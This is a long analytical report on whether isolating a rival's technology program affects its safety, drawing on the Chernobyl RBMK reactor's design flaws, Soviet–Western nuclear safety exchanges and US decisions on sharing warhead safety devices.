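# Does Isolating a Rival's Technology Program Make It More or Less Safety-Conscious?

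## What isolation cuts off and how safety can be judged from outside

Governments have often tried to slow a rival's technology program by isolating it, which means using sanctions, export controls or exclusion to cut it off from foreign goods, foreign experts or international bodies. They have done this with nuclear reactors, enrichment plants, missiles, airliners and rockets, and more recently with the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). A program can also isolate itself by refusing outside contact, through secrecy or policy. Self-isolation so often accompanies isolation by others that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

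Countries usually isolate a rival's technology program to keep the rival weaker. Isolation may also change how carefully the rival's engineers build and test their machines, and whether they report accidents. It is not obvious whether these practices would get better or worse. An airline that cannot buy approved parts may fit worse ones, which makes each flight more dangerous. It may also ground aircraft, which reduces the number of flights that could crash.

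The isolating state has a stake in its rival's safety, because fallout crosses borders and a badly controlled weapon can start an unintended war. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may want to keep its competitors safer for its own safety. It adds that help with making Chinese AI safer must not also make it more capable.

### Four kinds of loss

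The most familiar loss from isolation is access to goods. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) defines sanctions as coercive measures that withdraw normal trade and financial relations to influence a country's behavior. *Sanctions and Embargoes*, Caltech's guide for its researchers, explains that the United States imposes some sanctions alone and others to carry out United Nations Security Council resolutions. An export control is narrower. It requires a license for certain goods, software or know-how to leave a country, or bars them from leaving at all. The US government also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled goods and technology without a license. These measures could affect safety quite differently, because a broad trade embargo impoverishes a whole economy, while an Entity List entry may deprive only a single laboratory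 of one kind of machine.

Restrictions on goods can also affect people no government meant to punish. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led to sanctions on Russia and Belarus, the Flight Safety Foundation (2023) warned countries whose airlines still flew there that parts and service for their aircraft might be limited there.

A program can lose contact with foreign experts even where trade continues. China and the United States opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit that helped hold unofficial talks at the center in July 2026.

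Isolation can also exclude a country from the international bodies that set safety standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization for airlines and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear plants. An excluded country can still read the published standards, but it could lose the inspection visits, the confidential accident reports and the habit of answering other members' questions.

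Finally, a program can be sabotaged or attacked, as Iran's enrichment plants have been. This damages equipment and gives managers a reason to bury or disperse their sites and to treat every inspector as a possible spy. It also makes the program's safety record harder to interpret, because outsiders may not be able to tell a sabotaged machine from a badly built one.

### Safety culture and how engineers learn from each other

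An IAEA advisory group coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The group's 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give plant safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority. A manager shows it by keeping a reactor shut for safety reasons and explaining the delay to staff, and undermines it by paying bonuses on output alone. The group also asked governments to encourage international exchanges on safety and to minimize political and commercial obstacles to them. A policy of isolation that stops these exchanges goes against that advice.

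Three channels carry safety lessons between organizations, and isolation can block each of them. One is incident reporting, which means recording accidents and near-accidents and passing the lessons to others who run the same equipment. Reporting can also fail without isolation, because access to foreign experts helps little if an organization ignores its own. The standard example comes from the United States, which was under no sanctions. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, rose while the pressure fell. Operators trusted the rising level and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling pumps. Little harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the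 US regulator both investigated, and a senior engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the request was not acted on. Eighteen months after Davis-Besse, a similar sequence destroyed a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both the company and the regulator had disregarded several warnings.

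In a peer review, experts from other operators or countries inspect a plant or regulator. The IAEA, for example, sends teams of experienced foreign operators to nuclear plants when the host government asks. In its 1991 report, the IAEA group recommended using outside experts because they bring broader experience and good practices from elsewhere.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not capture and that engineers pass on by working together. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on how states acquire nuclear expertise, takes its definition from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and sent in a computer file, from tacit knowledge, which cannot be passed on by such impersonal means alone.

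The sociologist Harry Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a case in which Western scientists were the ones left out. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, with a quality factor, or Q, as high as 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland never got above about 50 million. Part of the skill was hanging the crystal on a thread without the thread draining its energy. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not reproduce the high Q there. The Russian returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the group measured a Q above 100 million, the first such result in the West. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford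 without a Russian present.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact, and only one involves anything that people hide or leave out of print. The rest include habits that an experimenter does not recognize as important, and steps that nobody thinks to mention because each side is worrying about different variables. Even a program with no secrets would therefore exchange less knowledge if its engineers stopped meeting foreigners. The visits also created trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow scientists believed the Russian figures, though they had not yet seen a high measurement. Isolation also removes that kind of evidence, leaving each side to guess how competent the other is.

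### What isolation might do to safety

The pessimistic prediction follows from these losses. Engineers who receive no foreign incident reports repeat mistakes that others have already made, and they fit substitute parts that the original manufacturer never tested. Officials classify more information, so lessons stop spreading even inside the country, and anyone who has fallen behind feels pressure to skip tests. Money may matter as much as knowledge. McLean and Whang (2021), in *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments*, found that governments under sanctions spend less on preparing for disasters and that economic losses from disasters then grow. Although the overall cost of sanctions tends to be low, governments protect the spending that keeps them in office and cut the rest. It is uncertain how far this result applies to a prized missile or reactor program. Such a program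 is rarely a low priority in the national budget, though its safety department may be one within the program.

Isolation could also improve safety. A program short of parts moves slowly, which can leave more time for testing. Engineers who cannot consult the supplier have to understand the machine themselves. And a country that wants to be readmitted has a motive to meet foreign standards, if it believes the offer. Iacoviello lists a credible commitment to lift sanctions upon compliance as one condition for their success. The same should hold for safety, because a country under a ban with no stated way out has nothing to work toward.

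Moreover, open trade does not guarantee attention to safety. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, a study of 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, found more major disasters where governments had made pro-market reforms. *Dying for Globalization?*, which covers 137 countries, proposes that global economic ties and the policies meant to attract them contribute to disasters by encouraging poor governance and violations of safety rules. But an economy that opens up may also build more factories, which could explain some of the extra disasters.

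Isolation may also matter less than the institutions of the isolated country. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), an article on industrial accidents, comes closest to addressing the question directly. It compares sanctions to a recession. Companies use their plants less, which lowers the risk of an accident, but they also earn less and cut spending on safety, which should raise the damage from accidents. A government can counter this by enforcing its regulations, and it has more reason to do so where voters can remove it. The article concludes that accident damage rises under sanctions only in nondemocratic countries.

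That conclusion is about industry in general, and a state weapons laboratory may not answer to voters even in a democracy. Isolation could also reduce safety indirectly, by weakening the institutions that protect it. Much of the older research on sanctions found that they worsened democracy and human rights in the countries they targeted.

### Care per unit and total hazard

Some of the disagreement arises because "safer" can refer to either care per unit or total hazard. Care per unit is how carefully a program builds and runs each reactor, rocket or aircraft. Total hazard is the danger from the whole program, which also depends on the program's size and power. Isolation can lower total hazard even while it reduces care per unit.

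As an invented example, suppose a connected country would run 30 nuclear plants, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident in any year. Suppose also that isolation would double the accident rate per plant but cut the number of plants to 10.

| | Connected | Isolated | Isolated, and each accident does twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a serious accident, per plant per year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
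| Expected accidents per year | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm per accident (arbitrary units) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Expected harm per year | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The connected country should expect an accident about every 33 years and the isolated one about every 50, even though each isolated plant is twice as likely to have one. But if the isolated country also has weaker containment buildings or slower emergency services, so that each accident does twice the harm, its expected harm is a third higher than the connected country's (last column). In general, expected harm is the number of units, times the accident rate per unit, times the harm per accident. Because the isolated country has a third as many plants, isolation reduces expected harm only if the other two factors, multiplied together, grow less than threefold.

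A family living beside one of the ten remaining plants cares about the accident rate per plant, while a neighboring government cares more about the total number of accidents. Whether a program has become more or less safety-conscious depends on how much care it takes per unit of activity, so a fall in the number of accidents does not settle the question without knowing how much the program was operating.

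### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing accident rates in isolated and connected programs is an unreliable way to measure isolation's effect on safety, because secretive governments are more likely to be isolated and also report fewer of their accidents. Washington, for instance, directs sanctions at governments over human rights violations, regional stability and nuclear or biological concerns, according to Caltech's summary, and a government with a covert weapons program has every reason to hide its accidents. Missing reports make isolated programs look safer than they are. Secrecy also makes programs less safe, since engineers cannot learn from accidents that nobody admits, so a researcher who obtained the true figures might overestimate the harm done by isolation. Poverty could also distort the comparison, because a poor country with old equipment would probably have more accidents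 under any foreign policy.

Official accident counts can mislead even when a government publishes them. China once gave each province "death ceilings" for several categories of accident, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that the number of reported deaths changed abruptly at the ceiling, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. The IAEA group had warned of the same problem in power plants, where punishment can teach workers to conceal errors.

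A program's own account of its safety is no better as evidence. The IAEA group expected every operator who read its description of safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed looking at tangible signs, such as unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation exposure, the backlog of repair orders and the time that safety systems spend out of service. Those figures are useful, but outsiders rarely see them for an isolated program. They have to rely more on events that a government cannot easily hide, such as an airliner crash, a failed launch or fallout drifting over a border, and on records that become available years later.

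Two comparisons can help separate the effects of isolation from those of secrecy, poverty and domestic politics. The first is between a program's safety before and after contact stopped. If the program was already careless, isolation did not make it so. If safety declined afterward, isolation may still not be the cause, since sanctions often coincide with a war or an economic crisis. The second comparison is with the same technology in a connected country. Connected countries have serious accidents too, as at Three Mile Island, so an isolated program's accidents are evidence against isolation only where they are more frequent or severe than those elsewhere.

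The remaining comparison is between the periods before and after contact resumed. The sapphire measurements are an unusually clear case, because Western laboratories had tried without success and got the result only after the visits. The effect of contact is rarely as clear for reactors and airlines, because foreign experts tend to return at the same time as foreign money, new equipment and sometimes a new government, any of which could improve safety without them.

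## Soviet nuclear power before and after Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The Soviet nuclear industry had worked for decades with little foreign contact, partly because of Western export controls but mainly because of Soviet government secrecy. Soviet investigators later wrote an unusually frank account of what the reactor's designers had known, which makes it possible to examine whether more foreign contact would have prevented the accident.

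The IAEA group that coined the term "safety culture" reviewed the accident twice. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet delegates told a meeting in Vienna that August, and the delegates blamed the accident almost entirely on the plant's operators. Two Soviet inquiries later found serious faults in the reactor, and the group revised its conclusions in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7. It still thought the operators had acted badly but put more weight on the reactor's design and Soviet regulation of it.

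### Two defects in the reactor

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that combines graphite and water in a way no other power reactor does, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and these must be slowed down to split atoms efficiently. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows them, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, while the water carries off heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons but the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so power rises. The extra power makes more steam, which raises power again. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

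Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. Power stays constant when reactivity is zero and grows when it is above zero. Less than 1 percent of the neutrons appear seconds late, and they normally keep the growth slow enough to control. Their share is called beta. Once reactivity exceeds beta, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that losing all the cooling water would briefly add 2 beta of reactivity and then push reactivity below zero, so that the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onward put the gain at 5 beta, with no self-shutdown.

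Efforts to get more energy from each load of fuel made the void effect larger. A new core contained extra neutron absorbers, which the designers let plants remove as the fuel burned. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the void coefficient started slightly negative, at −0.22 beta with 211 absorbers in place. With 32 left, the measured coefficient was +5.1 beta.

The second defect was in the control rods used to stop the reaction. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite below it. When operators raised the rod, the graphite kept water out of the channel, where it would have absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and another 1.25 meters below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so reactivity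 at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing section arrived. The rod moved at 0.4 meters a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to clear that column, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted. Operators tracked an "operating reactivity margin", roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption in the core. With a margin of about 30, an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly. With 15, the level at which the rules required a shutdown, it cut reactivity by less than one beta in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

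The Chernobyl operators were conducting a safety test to see whether a turbine slowing down after a blackout could keep the cooling pumps running. The plant should have done this test before the reactor entered service in December 1983. Power fell far below the planned 700 megawatts of heat, and the operators had to withdraw nearly all the control rods to hold it at even 200. They probably did not know their reactivity margin, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 meters from the control desk. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. In the most likely reconstruction, the descending rods raised reactivity in the lower part of the core, more water boiled, and the steam raised reactivity further until the reactor exploded.

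The IAEA group was not certain what began the surge, but it thought the exact trigger hardly mattered because either defect could have destroyed the reactor. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International rejected the idea that fast-flowing coolant had started boiling at the very bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable.

### What Soviet engineers knew

Warnings came more than ten years before the explosion. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad reactor released radioactivity. Officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But a ministry commission set up in May 1976 understood that the design was at fault, according to the Soviet inquiry led by N. A. Shteynberg, which the IAEA group reprinted. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, asked then for an additional, faster shutdown system, which Chernobyl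 still lacked in 1986. Those in charge of RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

Operators did receive new rules after Leningrad. They needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods and had to shut down below 15. Another article in Nuclear Engineering International explains that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Nothing in the reactor's documentation mentioned that at a low margin the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. An operator who broke the limit would therefore have expected the reactor to be harder to control, but would still have trusted the shutdown button.

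In 1977 the chief designer proposed inserting short rods from below during an emergency shutdown, which would have offset the effect of the graphite. Most reactors, including Chernobyl's fourth, never got this change. A fuel failure at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982 was another sign of the design's weakness, but that failure and the Leningrad accident led to very limited modifications at most.

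The clearest warning came late in 1983. Engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured a rise in reactivity as the control rods went in. Engineers found the same effect while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief design organization told all RBMK plants that it intended to bar operators from fully withdrawing more than 150 rods, but it never imposed the limit. The IAEA group wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people in the industry seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

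Soviet authorities concealed the causes of the Leningrad accident from operators. They did circulate a notice about the control rods, but they did not explain how dangerous the rods were or follow up. Someone who had read both the notice and the file on the Leningrad accident could have connected them, but the operators at Chernobyl had seen only the notice.

A capable regulator might have made the connection for them, but until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Shteynberg's commission found that Chernobyl's fourth reactor violated nine articles of the Soviet Union's 1974 nuclear safety rules. Those rules required the designers to list every violation and get permission for it. The designers listed none, and three state bodies approved the plant's safety report in 1975.

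### Contact with the West before the accident

The Soviet nuclear industry was never completely closed to foreigners. An American delegation visited the Soviet Union from June 15 to July 1, 1970, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Highlights of the U.S.S.R. nuclear power program--1970* (1970). The delegates noticed that Soviet engineers concentrated on preventing likely malfunctions and did not build elaborate backups against accidents they considered virtually impossible. Nobody told the delegates about the RBMK, so they were surprised in 1971 when the Soviet Union announced a 1,000-megawatt RBMK near Leningrad as a mature technology. *Soviet Energy Technologies*, a study written before Chernobyl, suggests that the hosts may have kept quiet because a rival Soviet organization had designed the RBMK.

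ERDA's *Soviet power reactors, 1974* (1975) describes another American delegation's tour of Soviet reactors in the fall of 1974. British engineers got closer to the RBMK. Tony Benn, then Britain's energy secretary, told Parliament that Britain and the Soviet Union had exchanged delegations, particularly because the RBMK resembled a British design (Hansard, 1976). In 1975 the Financial Times reported that British engineers who had toured Soviet plants were very impressed with the RBMK and had found ideas in it for their own program. Their admiration did not amount to a safety review, and it is unclear whether they saw data on the rods or the void coefficient.

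The British did not necessarily pass on what they learned at home, either. In Hansard (1986), an opposition member asked whether Britain had ever given the Soviet Union a safety assessment by the British state electricity generator of a reactor like Chernobyl's, and the minister answered only "No."

The most serious safety exchange took place in 1978. *Protocol of U.S. Visit of U.S.S.R. LWR Safety Delegation* (Shea, 1978), sent to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records two visits, one in each direction. The Soviet delegates saw American power plants and a test facility in Idaho where engineers studied losses of cooling water. They also handed over ten sets of rules, including the 1974 nuclear safety rules that Chernobyl's fourth reactor later turned out to violate. The Americans therefore had the rules but not the design details that would have shown the violations. None of the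 eight Soviet delegates came from the institute that designed the RBMK. Several worked on the VVER, a pressurized-water reactor closer to Western types.

The Soviet side proposed going further by exchanging computer codes and carrying out joint design calculations in 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the exchanges stopped. They resumed only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1985, according to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*.

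The break cannot have caused the defects. Ministries chose the RBMK for Chernobyl in 1969, engineers were measuring its void coefficient from 1973, and the government approved the technical design of the fourth reactor in December 1975. Soviet engineers discovered the rod effect without help during the break, but then failed to fix it. No one had corrected the design in the six years before the invasion either, despite the void measurements and the exchange visits.

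The break may still have hurt the Soviet Union. It began nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, when American plants were changing how they trained operators, laid out control rooms and studied earlier incidents. In his foreword to INSAG-7, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons. Engineers who had visited each other in 1978 could have discussed them in 1980. But the findings of the American inquiry were public, and the Soviet Union remained in the IAEA, where a Soviet official, Semenov, ran the department of nuclear energy and safety in the early 1980s. Soviet engineers could have studied the accident without American visitors, although meetings might have made its lessons harder to dismiss as a foreign problem. If the joint calculations had gone ahead, they might have covered only the VVER, since the delegation that proposed them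 included no one from the RBMK institute.

### The reactors Finland bought

Finland is a useful comparison because it bought Soviet reactors without being part of the Soviet system. Its plant at Loviisa uses the VVER-440, which the Soviet Union also installed at home and sold to its Eastern European allies. The Finns had the plant built to their own requirements, with Western equipment, and insisted on a containment structure, a strong building that holds in radioactivity if the cooling system breaks. *Soviet Energy Technologies* notes that this building had to be much larger than one for a Western reactor of the same power because the Soviet layout was so spread out.

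Buyers inside the bloc got less protection than Finland did at Loviisa. The earliest VVER-440s had only limited containment and almost no emergency core cooling, according to the *Program Overview* of the International Nuclear Safety Program, through which the US Energy Department later helped these plants. This difference is evidence that a customer's demands could change a Soviet reactor. But contact was not the only thing that set Finland apart, since it could also pay for the larger building and had a government that would refuse an inferior one.

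The Finnish demands may also have influenced Soviet practice. The next VVER at the Novovoronezh plant, a 1,000-megawatt reactor, was to have a containment structure, unlike the earlier ones. *Soviet Energy Technologies* speculates that growing contact with Western specialists had made Soviet officials more aware of safety. The RBMK had no foreign customer to make such demands. Shteynberg's commission noted that designers abroad had widely adopted multiple barriers against radioactivity in the 1960s and 1970s, but that the RBMK's designers had ignored the principle.

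Freer trade in reactor vessels might also have led the Soviet Union to build fewer RBMKs. In 1967 planners rated the RBMK worst of three options for Chernobyl on engineering and economic grounds, but they could obtain its equipment more easily. One obstacle to building larger VVERs was that each needs a huge steel vessel, while an RBMK consists of many separate tubes. However, the planners had other reasons to like the RBMK, including its ability to produce plutonium, and they preferred not to depend on foreigners for nuclear fuel.

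### Robots and mainframes

After the explosion, American export controls directly affected Soviet nuclear safety. A week into the disaster, Soviet contacts telephoned William Whittaker, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whose machines were already cleaning up Three Mile Island. They wanted robots to replace workers in the most radioactive areas. Export licensing took six months, according to Anderson's *U.S. Slow To Ease Export Controls On High-Tech Items*. By then the cleanup was nearly over, and it never used any American technology. Soviet robots had mostly failed, and 5,000 workers had absorbed an average of 25 rem of radiation each, five times the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker.

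Nobody knows how much of that dose Whittaker's robots would have prevented. They might have failed too, and Anderson calls the case extreme. Still, it shows how a control meant to keep advanced technology from the Soviet military could delay equipment for a plainly civilian use. Washington eventually approved the request, so the damage came from the licensing process, not from a refusal to help.

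Computers were a more lasting problem. To predict how an RBMK would behave, engineers had to model the flow of neutrons, heat and water together in three dimensions. Such models became available to Soviet engineers only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission partly blamed the poor safety analysis on "chronically outdated" Soviet computing. American controls on exports to the Soviet Union were very stringent during the 1980s, according to GAO (1990), a report by the US Congress's auditing agency.

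This is the best evidence that foreign restrictions, and not just Soviet secrecy, made the RBMK more dangerous. With better computers, the designers could have calculated how large a power surge to expect, which they had never done. But they did not need computers to discover the two defects, which measurements had already revealed. The commission also complained that managers disregarded discrepancies between different methods of calculation, and faster computers would not have changed that habit.

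The controls loosened as relations improved. Between 1987 and 1989 the United States approved $2.6 billion in export licenses for the Soviet Union and left about $1 billion unapproved, according to GAO. In 1990 the Commerce Department allowed Control Data, an American manufacturer, to ship six Cyber 960 mainframes worth $32 million for use in nuclear plant safety. Control Data believed they were the most powerful computers anyone had delivered to the Soviets, Tech Monitor reported. By the time the US government provided $21 million in export credits for the sale, the computers were already in use for civilian nuclear safety, according to Tech Monitor. In granting the license four years after the Chernobyl explosion, the US government in effect judged that a safer Soviet reactor was worth the risk of a diverted computer. It had weighed similar questions about whether to share the locks on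 nuclear warheads with Moscow.

### Reopening and repair

Outside experts were useful almost as soon as they had data. In their report for the Vienna meeting, the Soviets conceded some design flaws and promised longer control rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They did not reveal that the existing rods could raise power. Some analysts elsewhere could not reproduce a large enough surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts seem to have been the first to publicly suggest the rods as a cause, and Soviet experts admitted the effect at a conference in 1987. Foreigners thus identified a hidden defect within about a year from incomplete information, which suggests they might have found it earlier if anyone had shown them the design.

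Formal cooperation took longer. In March 1987 an NRC team toured Soviet plants, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. Its leader, Frederick Bernthal, told reporters the hosts were "very open" in answering questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*. But they were not eager to discuss a formal agreement. Some in Washington also resisted. At one meeting between agencies, a military officer climbed onto a chair and told the negotiators they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement, and on April 26, 1988, the second anniversary of the explosion, the two governments signed a memorandum that set up ten working groups. Their joint committee held its third meeting in Moscow in October 1990, according to the NRC.

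In May 1989, nuclear utilities from East and West also met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members share incident reports and inspect one another's plants. This gave Soviet operators two sources of safety information they had lacked. Previously, they had not even received full reports of accidents at Soviet plants.

The most important repairs to the RBMK did not wait for any of this. Soviet designers announced the main measures less than six weeks after the explosion. The IAEA group listed the changes that Soviet officials had reported to it by 1992:

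| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Time for ordinary rods to enter fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, acting in under 2.5 seconds |
| Reactivity margin in steady operation | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
| Minimum power for steady operation | No limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

Plants also added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core, which reduced the void effect. They replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water beneath the graphite. The fast system could remove more than 2 beta of reactivity in those 2.5 seconds. At Chernobyl, if the margin was low enough, the old rods would still have been adding reactivity at that point.

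Western governments concentrated on the wider problems of Soviet-designed plants, such as fire protection, training, emergency instructions and safety analysis. The IAEA began evaluating the plants in September 1990 at the request of the countries that ran them, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*. The American program aimed to make the plants safer and to get the highest-risk reactors closed. None of these had shut by October 1996, and one in Armenia had restarted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996). The Energy Department had expected a fairly short effort but now foresaw at least a decade of work costing about $500 million.

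Russian and American experts later met far more often. In January 1997 two nuclear safety centers, one near Chicago and one in Moscow, began working together. The Moscow center opened inside the institute that had designed the RBMK and had sent nobody to America in 1978. Within a few years the centers held 54 technical meetings, and their scientists spent 677 person-days in each other's countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They tested American accident-analysis codes against Russian reactor data so that engineers could rely on the codes' results for Soviet designs. Russian laboratories also contributed by measuring properties of reactor materials for which no earlier data existed.

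It is harder to say how much safer the plants became. Argonne National Laboratory's *International Safety Projects* credits the work, which covered 14 sites in eight countries, with improving safety culture and communication. But Argonne ran part of the program, so it was assessing its own work. The effect of contact would be hard to isolate even in an independent study, because the Soviet state collapsed during these years and foreign money arrived with the experts. The improvements to the RBMK are better documented, and Soviet engineers had begun them before the Americans returned.

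### Isolation or domestic failure?

The US program, INSP, judged that the most significant cause of unsafe Soviet-designed reactors was the isolation of the people who designed, ran and regulated them. They could not exchange information with the international nuclear community and had little contact even with their counterparts in allied countries. INSP ranked a lack of emphasis on safety second, saying that cheap electricity often took priority and regulators were unable to resist. It blamed the closed Soviet society for the isolation and did not mention Western export controls, so its judgment is about self-isolation. INSP also had some reason to see isolation as the main problem, because its own work was exchanging experts and equipment.

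The IAEA group instead emphasized the reactor's unsafe features, weak safety analysis, too little independent review, and a regulator that could not resist pressure for production. It also cited poor exchange of safety information, but it was referring to exchange among Soviet operators and between them and the designers.

On the RBMK, the group's explanation fits the evidence better. Shteynberg's commission found that engineers had known of all the faults in the shutdown system before the accident and had made clear proposals for fixing them. No one had both the authority and the desire to spend the money. Production pressure had even shaped the system's design. The design documents rejected the usual practice of dropping the rods rapidly on any emergency signal, because the electricity grid depended heavily on these plants. Under most accident conditions, the system was to reduce power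 gradually and keep the plant running.

Isolation probably removed a second chance to catch the mistake. The IAEA group was confident that an independent review would have exposed the defects. Foreign experts could have provided that review if the Soviet government had let them see the design and listened to them. A truly independent Soviet regulator could also have provided it.

American regulators had also ignored a warning, at Davis-Besse, while in full contact with the rest of the world. But after Three Mile Island, a presidential commission published what had gone wrong, and all American operators could read it. Soviet officials blamed the Leningrad accident on a faulty fuel channel, and the staff at Chernobyl continued to trust the shutdown button. More American visits or looser export controls would not have given the Chernobyl staff the Leningrad findings, which were already in Moscow.

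## Nuclear weapon safety devices: who was helped and who was refused

Countries with nuclear weapons keep their designs secret, which largely isolates their weapons programs even in peacetime. An engineer who suspects a hidden defect in a warhead, like the one in Chernobyl's control rods, cannot ask a foreign colleague to check it. But since the early 1960s, American officials have several times considered helping another nuclear power make its warheads safer. They helped Moscow but turned down China and Pakistan.

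Two kinds of device come up in these cases. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a weapon. A thief or rogue officer cannot arm the weapon without a code that the country's leaders control. An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping the weapon from arming until sensors detect conditions that normally occur only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a truck or burns in a crashed bomber should therefore stay unarmed.

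### Ding's four cases

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews.

| Country | Period | Technology | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple coded locks | Told Moscow about them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Shared them |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex safety and security methods | Withheld them |
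| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex safety and security methods | Withheld them |

Ding's explanation is that some safety technology is much harder to share than the rest. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own from little more than a description of the idea, and no American had to see a Soviet warhead. Later devices are more closely tied to the rest of the weapon, so an adviser has to know something about the warhead, and the country that owns it has to trust that the adviser is not a spy. Much of the skill is also tacit. Ding therefore argues that help with complex devices fails unless the engineers on both sides already know each other, a lesson that RAND applies to AI.

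The argument is plausible. Scientists from Moscow and Glasgow needed several weeks in each other's laboratories to reproduce a measurement on a sapphire crystal, even though they had no military secrets to protect. But Ding has only one case in which Washington shared complex methods, and that came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when much else had changed.

### Russia's laboratories open up

Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes in 1992. He recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that the Russian nuclear complex was short of money and badly demoralized. The US government had an unusually strong reason to help because it feared that weapons, materials or experts would slip out of Russian control.

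According to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, the United States and Russia did not yet have an agreement allowing close cooperation on warhead safety, so they let their laboratories discuss sensitive but unclassified matters while the two governments prepared to negotiate. Between October 1993 and March 1994, scientists, engineers and officials held four symposia, two in each country, to compare their experience.

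The governments signed an agreement in Moscow on December 16, 1994, and the cooperation under it became known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. According to its preamble, both countries wanted to handle warheads more safely by exchanging "accumulated experience", particularly as they took them apart. A presidential directive set out American policy on this work in March 1996, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, an archive of the exchange's documents.

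People who took part also stress trust. In a roundtable published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), one of them recalls telling an American official that there would be suspicion if only one side benefited. According to the Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, experts who met in 2014 called personal relationships indispensable and thought that countries could share good security practices without giving away sensitive information. People who have spent years on such exchanges may overrate them, but the order of events supports Ding, since the laboratories had been meeting for about two years before the governments signed anything on warheads.

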